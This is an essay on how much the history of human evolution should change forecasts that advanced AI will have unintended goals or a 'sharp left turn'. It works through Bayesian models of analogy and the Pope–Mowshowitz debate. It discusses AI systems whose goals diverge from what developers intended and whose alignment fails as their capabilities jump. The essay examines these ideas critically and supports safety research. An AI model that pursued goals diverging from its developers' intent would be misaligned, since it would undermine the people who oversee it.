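A more detailed description can look like stronger evidence without being any stronger. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky dates the break between human behaviour and fitness to some time after the introduction of farming, which he puts about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Suppose the probability that some break occurs is 0.9 under large divergence and 0.45 under small divergence, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the exact timing, given a break, has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under either hypothesis, the full description has probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.00045. The ratio is still 2 because the probability of the timing cancels out.

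The probability of the timing stops cancelling if the forecaster rewrites one hypothesis to fit the timing. "Large divergence, with a break at exactly that time" gives the timing a probability of 1 and raises the ratio against ordinary small divergence to 2,000. But this hypothesis is only one of about 1,000 equally specific versions of large divergence, so its starting odds should be 1,000 times lower. Multiplying the lower odds by the higher ratio gives the same answer as before. The error is to combine the ratio for the specific hypothesis with the starting odds for the general one.

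#### Descriptions chosen afterwards

A description can also mislead because somebody chose it after seeing the outcome. TekhneMakre accuses Cannell of this, arguing that no search can ever be misaligned if one takes an extreme result of the search and then declares that the search was always looking for it. Katja Grace met a similar objection when she suggested in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) that humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection" in a broad sense. Someone replied that this would support the claim that AI systems will eventually be good at surviving, not the claim that they will do roughly what people trained them to do.

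The same complaint applies to calling the case a failure. Selection favoured many traits in humans, including care for offspring and sexual jealousy, and people still show both. Someone who already knows that people do not pursue fitness, and then treats it as the one target that counts, has also chosen the standard to suit the result.

Choosing a description after looking through several can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. Suppose a case can be described in five ways, and each description has a 90% chance of looking like a failure under large divergence and a 30% chance under small divergence. If a writer chooses one description in advance and it looks like a failure, the ratio is 3. But if the writer looks through all five and reports one that looks like a failure, the reader learns only that at least one of them does. If the five are independent, the probability of that is almost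 100% under large divergence and 83% under small divergence (1 minus 0.7 to the fifth power), so the ratio falls to 1.2. In practice the descriptions overlap, so the ratio falls less. A writer looking for a success could overstate the evidence in the same way.

### Could someone else classify it the same way?

As a check, the forecaster can have someone classify the case without knowing which conclusion depends on the answer. The forecaster first writes a rule that specifies whose goals count, what selection favoured, how much success is enough, and the period over which to judge it. The other person gets the rule and the facts, with no mention of AI.

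What happened should be described using questions that anybody would answer the same way. "Did evolution fail to align humans?" is not such a question. A reply to *The Evolution Argument Sucks* notes that people have babies at a rate far better than chance and far below the maximum, and says that whether this counts as aligned "seems to be a matter of interpretation". Someone comparing the rate with chance would record a success, while someone comparing it with the maximum would record a failure. Anybody would answer no to "Do most people use every safe opportunity to have more descendants?" and yes to "Are there far more humans than other great apes?", so both of these questions are suitable.

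A forecaster can also test their verdict on the human case by judging a similar case involving AI. A commenter on the dialogue between Cannell and TekhneMakre asks Cannell to imagine a single superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising their number of descendants. Would that be an alignment success? Anyone who would call the human case a success but this one a failure is using two standards, and should choose one before estimating any probabilities.

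## Carrying the result over to the new case

A forecaster who has worked out how strongly the source case favours the general factor still has to work out what that implies for the target. The correlation formula handled this step only by assuming that the next case is of the same kind as the source. People disagree about whether AI training is the same kind of thing as natural selection, so this step needs its own model.

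### The general-factor model

Let S be the outcome in the source case, T the outcome in the target case, and G the general factor. In the evolution example, G could be the claim that selecting systems by their results usually produces agents with goals far from what was selected for. S is then a neutral description of how humans turned out, and T the claim that advanced AI systems will have goals far from the ones their developers intended.

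The model assumes that G affects S and T separately and that S bears on T only through G. Somebody who already knew whether G was true would learn nothing more about T by hearing how humans turned out. The forecast after observing S is then a weighted average:

P(T | S) = P(G | S) × P(T | G) + P(not-G | S) × P(T | not-G)

The following numbers are illustrative. They imply a likelihood ratio of 3 for G, which is probably higher than the human record supports on the question of goals.

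| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| P(G) | 0.3 |
| P(S given G) | 0.9 |
| P(S given not-G) | 0.3 |
| P(T given G) | 0.6 |
| P(T given not-G) | 0.1 |

Before the forecaster considers S, the forecast for T is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. The total probability of S is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.48, and 0.27 of that comes from G being true. So P(G | S) is 0.27/0.48, or 0.5625. The new forecast for T is 0.5625 × 0.6 + 0.4375 × 0.1, or about 38%. Considering S triples the odds on G but multiplies the odds on T by only about 1.85.

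The factor shrinks because T is an imperfect sign of G. With these numbers, G has a 72% chance of being true if T is going to happen and a 16% chance if it isn't. S therefore has a probability of about 73% if T is going to happen (0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.3) and about 40% if it isn't, a ratio of 1.85. Under this model, evidence can never be stronger for T than for G, and it is equally strong only if T happens whenever G is true and never otherwise.

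There is also a ceiling, shown in the next table, which varies only how strongly the source case favours G.

| Likelihood ratio for G | P(G) afterwards | Forecast for T | Odds on T multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 56% | 38% | 1.85 |
| 10 | 81% | 51% | 3.1 |
| 100 | 98% | 59% | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% | 4.5 |

Someone who thinks evolution almost proves G should still put the probability of T at only 60%. Going higher would require a reason to raise P(T | G), and that reason has to come from facts about AI.

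### What the size of the change depends on

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, by Dardashti, Hartmann, Thébault and Winsberg, contains a general formula for the change. In the notation used here, it is:

P(T | S) − P(T) = P(G) × P(not-G) × [P(S | G) − P(S | not-G)] × [P(T | G) − P(T | not-G)] / P(S)

With the numbers above, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.48, or 13 percentage points. If any factor on the right is zero, the forecast doesn't change. This happens when the forecaster is already certain about G, and when the forecaster is nearly certain, the forecast changes very little. If P(G) starts at 99%, the same evidence would raise the forecast from 59.5% to 59.8%. If P(G) starts at 2%, the forecast would rise from 11% to about 13%.

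This is why a general factor shared by the source and target is useful only if we are uncertain about it. Any two physical systems share some background assumptions, such as the number of dimensions of spacetime, but physicists are already so confident of these that an experiment on a fluid can't transfer much support through them to a claim about black holes. Evolution and AI training likewise both obey the laws of physics, but that shouldn't change anyone's forecast.

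More source cases would help, but with diminishing returns. In an example from Dardashti and colleagues, each successful experiment multiplies the odds that the shared assumption is true by 1.9. If physicists initially give that assumption more than a 50% chance, the gains level off after three or four experiments.

Their network also has a link that the model above leaves out. The experimenter's readings are evidence about whether the model of the fluid is right, but they could be misleading. The evolution example has a similar problem, because people disagree about whether humans' goals have diverged. Suppose the historical record looks like divergence 90% of the time when goals have diverged and 20% of the time when they haven't. If S now stands for real divergence and the forecaster sees only the record, the likelihood ratio for G falls from 3 to about 2. The forecast for T then rises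 to 33% instead of 38%.

The assumption that S bears on T only through G could also be wrong. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so human goals could influence an AI system's goals directly, whether or not selection processes in general tend to produce divergence. A forecaster who thinks this matters should estimate its effect separately, because it depends on what humans want, not on how they came to want it.

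### Whether an analogy can raise a probability at all

The model assumes that an analogy can make its conclusion more probable. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, and about what makes some analogies better than others.

Mary Hesse's influential account, from 1963, distinguishes *material* analogies from merely formal ones. In a formal analogy, the same mathematics fits two otherwise unrelated things, as when equations from quantum mechanics fit certain financial transactions. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, set out her three conditions for an analogy that can support a conclusion:

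- The source and target share features that people could recognise as similar before anyone made the argument.
- There is a serious possibility that whatever connects those features to the outcome in the source also connects them in the target.
- Nobody knows of a difference between the two that directly undermines the conclusion.

Inferring a drug's effect on people from its effect on mice can meet all three. The argument from evolution to AI plausibly meets the first, since both processes repeatedly change a system and keep the changes that do better. Most of the disagreement is about the third. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, for example, Pope attributes humanity's sudden rise in capability to causes peculiar to evolution.

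John Norton doubts that any general schema justifies inferences by analogy. On his view, a good one is justified by some particular fact about the two systems, such as their belonging to a class whose members behave alike. This seems like sound advice for forecasters, since it tells them to investigate G instead of adding up resemblances. The black-hole network supports him to some extent, because the matching equations don't appear in it. Dardashti and colleagues treat the match as a clue that helped physicists find the shared assumption, and all the confirmation comes through that assumption. The diagram of an outer process producing an inner one, which fits both evolution and AI training, is the same sort of clue.

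#### Plausibility or evidence

Paul Bartha thinks an analogy can justify giving its conclusion a real starting probability but can never confirm it in the Bayesian sense, because the resemblances are usually known already. He bases the starting probability on a principle of symmetry. If someone would bet heavily on a claim in a familiar field, it would be incoherent to give the matching claim in another field no chance, unless there was decisive evidence against it.

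Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022), in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, object that this is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because analogies can add support to a claim people already find plausible. Most mathematicians already took the Riemann hypothesis seriously when Pierre Deligne proved a close counterpart in another branch of mathematics in 1973, and several experts count his proof among the best reasons to believe the hypothesis.

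A silly example shows that the symmetry principle is too strong. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so it's plausible that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. But one can also subtract a pointless term from the formula for area, a sine raised to the power of zero. That term is always 1, so the square still has the largest value. If the exponents then go up by one for the three-dimensional version, the sine term is no longer constant and the formula no longer measures volume. There is little reason to think that a cube maximises this quantity, yet the symmetry principle applies to that claim just as it does to the claim about volume.

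Nappo and colleagues conclude that an analogy can raise a probability in the ordinary Bayesian way if it provides new evidence, such as a new proof. An analogy that provides no new evidence can still reasonably influence the starting probability.

A forecaster should use the analogy only once. Someone who starts at 25% partly because of how humans turned out has already taken evolution into account, and moving from there to 38% would count it twice. The 25% has to be what the forecaster would have said without knowing the result. Dardashti and colleagues think experiments on fluids avoid Bartha's problem because they produce new observations. That reason doesn't apply to the argument from evolution, which produces none.

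#### How little the argument needs

The requirement that S bear on T only through G is stricter than necessary if we only want to know whether the forecast should go up. Nappo and Cangiotti replace it with weaker conditions, which they illustrate with an argument Galileo published in 1610. A few days after new moon, he saw that the boundary between the Moon's bright and dark parts was wavy instead of smooth. The same thing happens on Earth at sunrise, when sunlight reaches the mountains while the valleys are still dark. He concluded that the Moon had mountains and valleys too.

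Here T is the claim that the Moon has mountains, S is the match between the two patterns of light and shadow, and G is the claim that the Earth and the Moon are the same kind of body, with similarly uneven surfaces. A theorem by Roche and Shogenji shows that S raises the probability of T if the following conditions hold. The forecaster must be uncertain about T, S and G. G must make T more probable, and S must be more probable if G is true than if it is false. S must also not make T less probable, whether we assume that G is true or that it is false.

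The argument can fail without the last condition. Suppose somebody draws a card from a full pack and reports that it is black. The report doubles the chance that the card is the ace of spades, which is certainly an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13, because the report doubles the chance of each black ace and rules out both red ones. So showing that the human case is evidence for G, and that G is evidence for T, isn't enough to show that the human case is evidence for T. The human case might also make T less likely in some other way.

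Like the black-hole theorem, these conditions give only the direction of the change, so anyone who wants a number still has to estimate every probability in the model. Suppose S adds a little support of its own when G is true, so that T has a 65% chance given both instead of 60%. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the forecast rises from 25% to 41% rather than to 38%.

### The objection that the shared factor is only assumed

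In a 2019 paper, Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich argue that experiments on fluids can't confirm anything about black holes because the reasoning is circular. Hawking's derivation assumes that quantum field theory applies to black holes. Any argument that carries a result over from the fluid needs the same assumption, which is part of what was in doubt. As Nappo and Cangiotti describe the objection, scientists have no access to black holes, so they can't check that a black hole belongs to the same class as the fluid.

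The analogous complaint about AI is that evolution shows at most how natural selection behaves. Applying that to AI training requires assuming that training behaves the same way, which is the question at issue.

Nappo and Cangiotti reply that begging the question is a fallacy in deductive arguments but needn't be one in inductive arguments. Galileo assumed, without independent proof, that light behaved on the Moon as it does on Earth, yet it seems absurd to say that the wavy line gave no support at all to the existence of lunar mountains. Similarly, someone using the Bayesian network only has to give the shared factor some chance of being real, not know that it is.

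Galileo had the advantage of observing his target, though. He saw the wavy line on the Moon and worked back to a cause. The arguments about black holes and AI go in the opposite direction, from similar causes to an effect that nobody has observed in the target. Nappo and Cangiotti accept this difference and compare the black-hole case to extrapolating from mice to people. But medical researchers have tested many drugs in both mice and people, so they have some idea of how often that extrapolation works. Nobody has a similar record for extrapolating from evolution to AI.

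They also object that the black-hole network gives the shared assumption a better than even chance of being true at the start. The theoretical result behind that figure holds only under certain conditions, and it is an open question whether black holes meet them. The theorem still holds with a lower starting probability, but the experiments then provide much less support.

So the objection doesn't show that the source case is worthless, but it does identify a number that the source case can't supply. Suppose G is true of blind selection processes, and let *c* be the probability that AI development is enough like one for G to apply. If T has a 60% chance when G applies and a 10% chance when it doesn't, then:

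P(T | G) = c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.1

With c at 1, P(T | G) is the original 60%, and the forecast rises from 25% to 38%. With c at 0.5, P(T | G) is 35%, and the forecast rises from 17.5% to 24%. With c at 0.1, the forecast rises from 11.5% to about 13%. Further study of human evolution would not raise c, because c depends on how people build AI.

### What plays evolution's part in AI development

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, gives three requirements that AI development would have to meet for evolution to be a good model of it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can.) First, an automated outer process must search for an inner algorithm. Second, the outer process must do the real design work, so that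 the programmers don't understand what it has built. Third, the inner algorithm must be intelligent without help from the outer process. Humans meet the third requirement, since a person can think about a hard question without any further evolution.

There are at least three candidates for evolution's role, and each one changes what corresponds to everything else.

| Human case | If it is the training algorithm | If it is the programmers | If it is a search over learning algorithms |
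|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Programmers | Automated search |
| Genome | The network's trained settings | Code for training and running the system | The learning algorithm it finds |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the network works out while in use | Training | A training run of that algorithm |
| Adult human | The network in use | The trained network | The trained network |

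#### The training algorithm

Hubinger and colleagues use this mapping, and the illustrative P(T | G) of 60% is based on it. Gradient descent involves no understanding of the network's goals. If blind selection tends to produce unintended goals, gradient descent seems likely to produce them.

Byrnes doubted that the resulting network would be an AGI by itself. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store what an adult knows, so evolution had to build a good learner that acquires most of its knowledge within a lifetime. Gradient descent can store huge amounts of knowledge in a network directly, which puts less pressure on the network to become good at learning for itself. Programmers would also need two algorithms that could each build up an understanding of the world, one for training and one inside the network. Byrnes expected them to find it easier to keep the training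 algorithm running while the system was in use.

Byrnes called this the weakest link in that part of the argument and said that if such networks became AGI, the evolution analogy would plausibly be fine. The main example in 2021 was GPT-3. Language models trained in broadly this way have since become far more capable, so it would be a mistake to give this mapping a low weight based on the 2021 argument alone.

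#### The programmers

Byrnes prefers a mapping in which engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, and a training run corresponds to a human lifetime. On this view, Byrnes says, AI comes from intelligent design rather than evolution.

One argument for it is that engineers have always borrowed from nature this way. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds without repeating the evolution that produced them. Another is that people invented and understood every well-known learning algorithm, even though nobody understood the networks those algorithms produced.

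If programmers take the role of evolution, G applies much less directly, because it was a claim about blind selection, and programmers can anticipate a problem, inspect what they've built and change the design. P(T | G) might then be only 20%. It should stay above the 10% for P(T | not-G), because programmers also work by trial and error. Byrnes expects them to start with whatever reward function is easy and obvious, and adjust it when the system misbehaves.

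This mapping also suggests a different source case. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's picture of the brain as two interacting systems, one that learns from experience and one that steers the learning. The steering system corresponds roughly to the reward function that programmers write. The relevant evidence would then be how well innate drives shape what people come to want over a lifetime, rather than whether evolution got what it selected for. This shaping happens in every child, so there are billions of cases to study, though they all involve much the same brain design.

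How closely the programmers supervise the system also matters. *A lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a later suggestion by Byrnes. He imagines an intelligent designer called Ev who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. Programmers who check on their system every day are very unlike Ev, but those who leave it to learn on its own for long periods are more like her and should raise their P(T | G) accordingly.

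#### A search over learning algorithms

The closest match to evolution would be an automated search that designs a learning algorithm from scratch, runs it until it has learned about the world, and then changes the algorithm and starts again. G would apply to this almost without qualification, so P(T | G) might be 80%. But Byrnes thinks hardly anyone will build AGI this way.

Automated search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as programs that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles. Byrnes guesses that each trial of an early AGI algorithm would last at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. Programmers would look at the result, work out what had gone wrong and fix it, rather than wait for a search that made one tiny change per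 trial. Even if the search succeeded, the algorithm it found would probably run slowly. For example, a network might have to sort a list by multiplying matrices, when a programmer who knew it was sorting could have used ordinary sorting code.

#### The effect on the forecast

The table below applies each mapping to the same evidence from evolution. P(G), P(S | G) and P(S | not-G) are as before, and P(T | not-G) stays at 10%. The values for P(T | G) are illustrative and are not Byrnes's.

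| What plays evolution's part | P(T given G) | Forecast before | Forecast after | Odds on T multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over learning algorithms | 80% | 31% | 49% | 2.2 |
| Training algorithm | 60% | 25% | 38% | 1.85 |
| Programmers | 20% | 13% | 16% | 1.2 |

Two people could agree on everything about human evolution and still end up at 16% and 49%.

The forecasts in the last row are low because P(T | not-G) stays at 10%, so they don't show that AI designed by programmers would be safe. Rejecting an analogy is a reason to update less on it, but isn't in itself a reason for optimism, since somebody might expect unintended goals for reasons unrelated to evolution. Byrnes expects very difficult alignment problems in both the engineered and the evolution-like scenarios, and has no idea which would be safer. A forecaster with that outlook might set P(T | G) at 30% and P(T |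 not-G) at 23%. The forecast would then start at 25%, and the evidence from evolution would raise it to only 27%.

A forecaster who is unsure about the mapping should average the values of P(T | G), weighting each by the probability that the corresponding process determines the system's goals. With weights of 60% for the training algorithm, 35% for the programmers and 5% for a search over learning algorithms, the average is 47%. The evidence from evolution then raises the forecast from 21% to 31%.

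The weights also depend on the general factor in question. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on what natural selection can teach us about AI, describes an argument by optimists that because AI systems won't be products of natural selection, there's no reason to expect them to have humanlike drives for dominance. The general factor there is competition between organisms to survive and reproduce. Gradient descent adjusts a network without making it compete for offspring, so it could be a good stand-in for evolution in forecasts about unintended goals but a poor one in forecasts about selfishness.

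## The comparison case that nobody has observed

All of these forecasts used a made-up value of 30% for P(S | not-G), the probability that the source case would have turned out as it did without the general factor. The forecast depends far more on this number than on P(S | G). In the example where the training algorithm stands in for evolution, raising P(S | G) from 90% to 100% increases the forecast for T only from 38% to 39%. Lowering P(S | not-G) from 30% to 1% increases the forecast to 59%. Raising it to 90% returns the forecast to the original 25%.

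Nobody can measure P(S | not-G) for evolution the way researchers can measure its equivalent for a medical test. It is hard even to say what an Earth without the general factor would be like, because "there is no general factor" covers every world in which other causes were at work. Estimating P(S | not-G) therefore means asking what else could have produced the outcome.

In 2023, Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, debated the sharp left turn, and their disagreement was largely about this number. Here S is the abrupt rise of human capability together with the break between human goals and genetic fitness, T is a similar event in AI, and G is whatever general tendency would make such events common.

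### Two explanations of the human jump

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that an AI system will at some point start to work well far outside its training conditions, mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will fail at the same time. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because accurate thinking is useful for any goal, but that nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the goals its developers intended. If this is right, it should apply to natural selection as well as to AI training, which makes it a candidate for G.

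Soares's evidence is the human case, which he calls "the one real example of intelligence being developed". Like Yudkowsky, he points out that humans don't pursue genetic fitness, even though they can now reason about it. Yet their capabilities rose so sharply that their machines now outdo every animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Soares expected some readers to object that humans pulled ahead simply by inventing culture, and that nothing inside an existing culture could do the same. He chose not to argue the point there.

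Pope develops that objection. In other animals, he argues, what each generation learns during its life is lost when it dies. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. Humans pass some of what they learn to their children through culture. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

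On this account, brains improved smoothly, and human capability jumped when culture removed a bottleneck. AI developers have no such bottleneck, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of repeatedly running billions of steps of learning, deleting the system and making one small change to its design. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects either process to produce a smaller jump than culture did, and he expects developers to be able to study it in advance.

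He explains the break with genetic fitness separately. People today are new brains that learned in a new environment, not ancestral humans who moved to one, so the difference between ancient and modern behaviour doesn't show what a trained system does when its surroundings change.

### Near 0 or near 1

In a comment replying to Mowshowitz, Pope put the disagreement in terms of probabilities. As he reads Soares, the human sharp left turn had a probability near 1 if the general factor exists and near 0 if it doesn't, so observing it is very strong evidence for the factor. Pope thinks the probability was near 1 even without the factor, which makes the likelihood ratio about 1. (Soares's essay gives no such probabilities, so the "near 0" is Pope's interpretation.)

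Pope illustrates his view with an imaginary carmaker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other carmakers worry that their own cars will explode too once the cars become powerful enough. Investigators then discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and have been fitting armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Pope says other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this, and should not suspect a general factor of "explodeyness" that affects all carmakers.

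Suppose the other carmakers initially think there is a 20% chance of explodeyness and a 5% chance that EVO-Inc. did something like fitting landmines. Suppose also that either would certainly make cars explode and nothing else would. When the carmakers hear about the explosions, they should raise the probability of explodeyness to 83%. When they find the landmines, they should lower it back to 20%, because the landmines would have caused explosions with or without explodeyness.

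This reasoning is behind Pope's rule that if we understand the mechanism behind the human sharp left turn, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. But the rule holds only if the mechanism was enough by itself to cause the turn. If the landmines had only a 50% chance of making the cars explode, finding them would leave the probability of explodeyness at 33%, still well above the original 20%.

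Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, draws a different lesson from the carmaker. He argues that if a major corporation fitted landmines to its cars and still dominated the market, that would be worth knowing when deciding whether to trust companies to avoid obvious dangers. This changes the general factor from cars' tendency to explode to companies' tendency to be reckless. Because the landmines explain the explosions, the explosions aren't evidence that cars in general tend to explode, but the decision to fit landmines could be evidence that companies are reckless, at least if the managers had been human.

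#### When the forecaster isn't sure who is right

Culture may not fully explain the human jump, and some critics think Pope gets the evolutionary history wrong. A forecaster who can't decide whether Pope is right needs a value of P(S | not-G) that reflects both possibilities. Suppose S was certain if G exists. If G doesn't exist, suppose S was still certain if causes peculiar to evolution were sufficient, as Pope believes, but had a 1% chance if they weren't.

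| Chance that causes peculiar to evolution were sufficient | P(S given not-G) | Likelihood ratio for G |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1 |

A forecaster who gives Pope's view a 50% chance should average the probabilities of S under the two views, which gives a ratio of only 2. Averaging the ratios themselves, 100 and 1, would wrongly give about 50. Even a 10% chance that ordinary causes were sufficient reduces the ratio from 100 to about 9. Explanations other than Pope's also raise P(S | not-G), such as Paul Christiano's suggestion that selection came to favour technological ability only late.

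### What the two cases have to share

Mowshowitz objects that Pope's rule would exclude nearly every argument from past cases, since somebody can usually explain a past case by a mechanism that doesn't directly apply to the new one. Pope answers that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other. For example, the pattern of dust on his pillow is no guide to North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

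Pope would build detailed causal models of evolution and AI training rather than rely on how similar the two are. He would use the human outcome to update the causes in the evolution model, apply those changes to any causes that also appear in the AI model, and see what the AI model then predicts. This is the general-factor calculation with several possible factors instead of one.

He argues that the same cause can have different effects in different structures. If more optimisation produces more progress, then training larger AI models for longer will keep improving them roughly as it has so far. The same principle implies explosive progress in human evolution, where culture suddenly put a vast amount of learning to use. A second principle is that agents simply do what their rewards train them to do. This is fairly reassuring about AI, but it also predicts that ancestral and modern humans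 will behave very differently, because they learned from different experiences. Human history could therefore confirm both principles without making a sharp left turn in AI any more likely.

Pope does accept evidence from human brains when the structure is similar enough. People learn from far less data than developers used to train GPT-4, so he infers that there must be designs that need much less data.

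Mowshowitz thinks the structures are more alike than Pope does. He compares AI systems doing AI research with humans working out how to train other humans, and AI systems seeking new data with people preparing material to teach their children. Pope calls the first resemblance low and the second moderate. If Mowshowitz is right, the human jump is still relevant even if culture explains it, because it suggests a different general factor, that progress speeds up sharply once learners can pass on what they have learned. The human case could be good evidence for that factor even if it is no evidence for the one Soares proposed.

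How well Pope's mechanism applies to AI could also change as training methods change. Pope lists what a developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons as in human evolution:

- deliberately create an inner optimiser whose training objective doesn't mention human values;
- give it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer optimiser;
- let it run without supervision.

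Mowshowitz calls much of this list unnecessary, since an inner optimiser could cause trouble without being deliberate or a billion times stronger. Pope replied that the list was only about jumps with the same cause as the human one. In a later comment under Pope's essay, a reader asked whether models that reason at great length about hard problems now more or less meet the conditions. Another reader thought not, because training can respond to the content of a model's reasoning, whereas selection cannot respond to what an animal perceives, and because the model doesn't start each problem from scratch as a newborn animal does. The same reader expected developers to move models away from reasoning in human language, which would weaken the first difference.

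### A slow, fitness-loving humanity

Mowshowitz proposes a test of whether the human case is evidence at all. Suppose civilisation had taken millions of years to reach its present state, with steady gains in capability, and people had consciously aimed mostly at their genetic fitness. He says it would seem crazy for people in that world to have the same expectations about AI as we do, so what happened in our world must be evidence.

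Pope answered that such a world is almost impossible. It would contradict nearly all his models of how optimising processes gain capabilities, and his expectations about AI would then depend on whatever models he adopted instead. Mowshowitz found it less strange. He said he could write a novel about a culture that honours people for maximising their genetic fitness, and that such a culture might help explain why civilisation developed so slowly.

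Another participant warned that a world isn't plausible just because someone can write a story about it. Calling a world impossible means that an author who tried to describe it would run into major holes, and would have to ignore them or cover them with more unrealistic assumptions. The slow rise looks like the harder part of Mowshowitz's novel. Unusual customs could make people value descendants, but the author would still have to explain why knowledge passed from parents to children took millions of years to accumulate.

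But a world that is hard to imagine may still have been possible. Pope worked out his explanation already knowing the outcome, and an explanation that fits the known outcome can make other outcomes look less likely than they were.

Mowshowitz conceded the main logical point, that there is no reason to cite the path of human evolution as evidence if it was sufficiently *overdetermined*, meaning that it would have happened whether or not the general factor exists. In that case, he said, people should discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable. But he added that for most people those mechanisms were not obvious until they saw the result. He also wondered whether Pope had already learned the lesson of evolution elsewhere and so no longer noticed that it was a lesson.

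### Conservation of expected evidence

Mowshowitz's test relies on a rule called *conservation of expected evidence*. Before an observation, a person's present credence in a claim must equal the average of the credences they might have afterwards, weighted by the chance of each:

P(G) = P(S) × P(G | S) + P(not-S) × P(G | not-S)

So if one result would lower somebody's credence, the other has to raise it. Mowshowitz uses the same reasoning against his own side elsewhere in his response. Alignment techniques have so far worked on a variety of models, and he accepts that this must be at least slightly good news, because the opposite result was possible and would have been bad news.

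The rule also determines how much the credence must rise. Suppose a forecaster gives G a 50% chance and would have lowered this to 10% after seeing the alternative history. If the alternative had a 2% chance, it contributes 0.02 × 10%, or 0.2 percentage points, to the 50% average. The actual history, which had a 98% chance, must contribute the other 49.8 points, so the new credence is 49.8/0.98, or 50.8%. If the alternative had a 40% chance, the same calculation gives 46/0.6, or 77%.

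| Chance of the alternative history | Credence in G after the actual history | Likelihood ratio for G |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.8% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 54% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 77% | 3.3 |

In every row, the alternative history would have been strong evidence against G, dividing its odds by 9. So knowing that we would have thought very differently in another world shows that our own history is evidence, but not that it is strong evidence. Mowshowitz is right that our history has some weight unless the alternative was impossible, and Pope is right that this weight is negligible if the alternative was nearly impossible. They still disagree about how probable the alternative was, which the rule can't settle.

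The world in the test is also extreme, and a forecaster should consider milder alternatives. Later in the exchange, Mowshowitz imagined a world where the human jump came later and more gradually, and where people's values held up better in unfamiliar situations. Suppose this milder world had a 20% chance and observing it would have cut the credence in G from 50% to 40%, while the extreme world keeps its 2% chance. The actual history then raises the credence to 53.6%, compared with 50.8% when only the extreme world is considered. Most of the rise to 53.6% comes from the milder world, even though the extreme one would have been much more shocking.

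#### Can one result favour optimists and the other favour nobody?

One commenter on Mowshowitz's response accepted that the alternative history would have strengthened the case for optimism about AI "by a lot", but denied that its absence is evidence for pessimism. The commenter thought evolution was so much worse than human developers at alignment that many outcomes were possible and the actual one was unsurprising.

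Taken literally, this breaks the rule. If the alternative had any real chance of happening and would have favoured the optimists, learning that it didn't happen must favour the pessimists somewhat. The commenter could say the alternative was so unlikely that the effect is tiny, but that is hard to reconcile with the claim that many outcomes were possible.

The view can still be defended, because knowing that one alternative didn't happen is less specific than knowing what did. Suppose three histories were possible. In one, with a 10% chance, humans rose slowly and pursued genetic fitness, which would have cut the credence in G from 50% to 10%. In another, also with a 10% chance, humans gained intelligence, lost all interest in having children and died out, which would have raised it to 90%. The actual history had the remaining 80% chance, so observing it leaves the credence at exactly 50%.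 It isn't evidence for either side, because it was better than one alternative and worse than the other. A defender of this view has to say what the worse history was and why it was about as likely as the better one.

The rule also applies when someone says in advance that they will ignore some evidence. Soares says that language models' ability to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions is not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is. His view is consistent, but if there was a fair chance that the models would do badly on moral questions, it means he couldn't have treated that failure as strong evidence that alignment is hard.

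### Evidence that everyone already had

People knew how human evolution had turned out long before anyone proposed a general factor behind sharp left turns. This raises what philosophers of science call the *problem of old evidence*, the difficulty of explaining how already known facts can support a new hypothesis.

The standard example is the orbit of Mercury, which shifts slightly over time in a way that Newtonian mechanics could not explain. Physicists had known about the shift for a long time when Einstein discovered that general relativity could explain it. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger, 2015) describes this discovery as giving the theory substantial support, more than some new observations did. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesian theory can't explain this support. According to *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), his argument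 is that if the probability of the data is already 1, then its probability given the hypothesis is also 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of the hypothesis unchanged.

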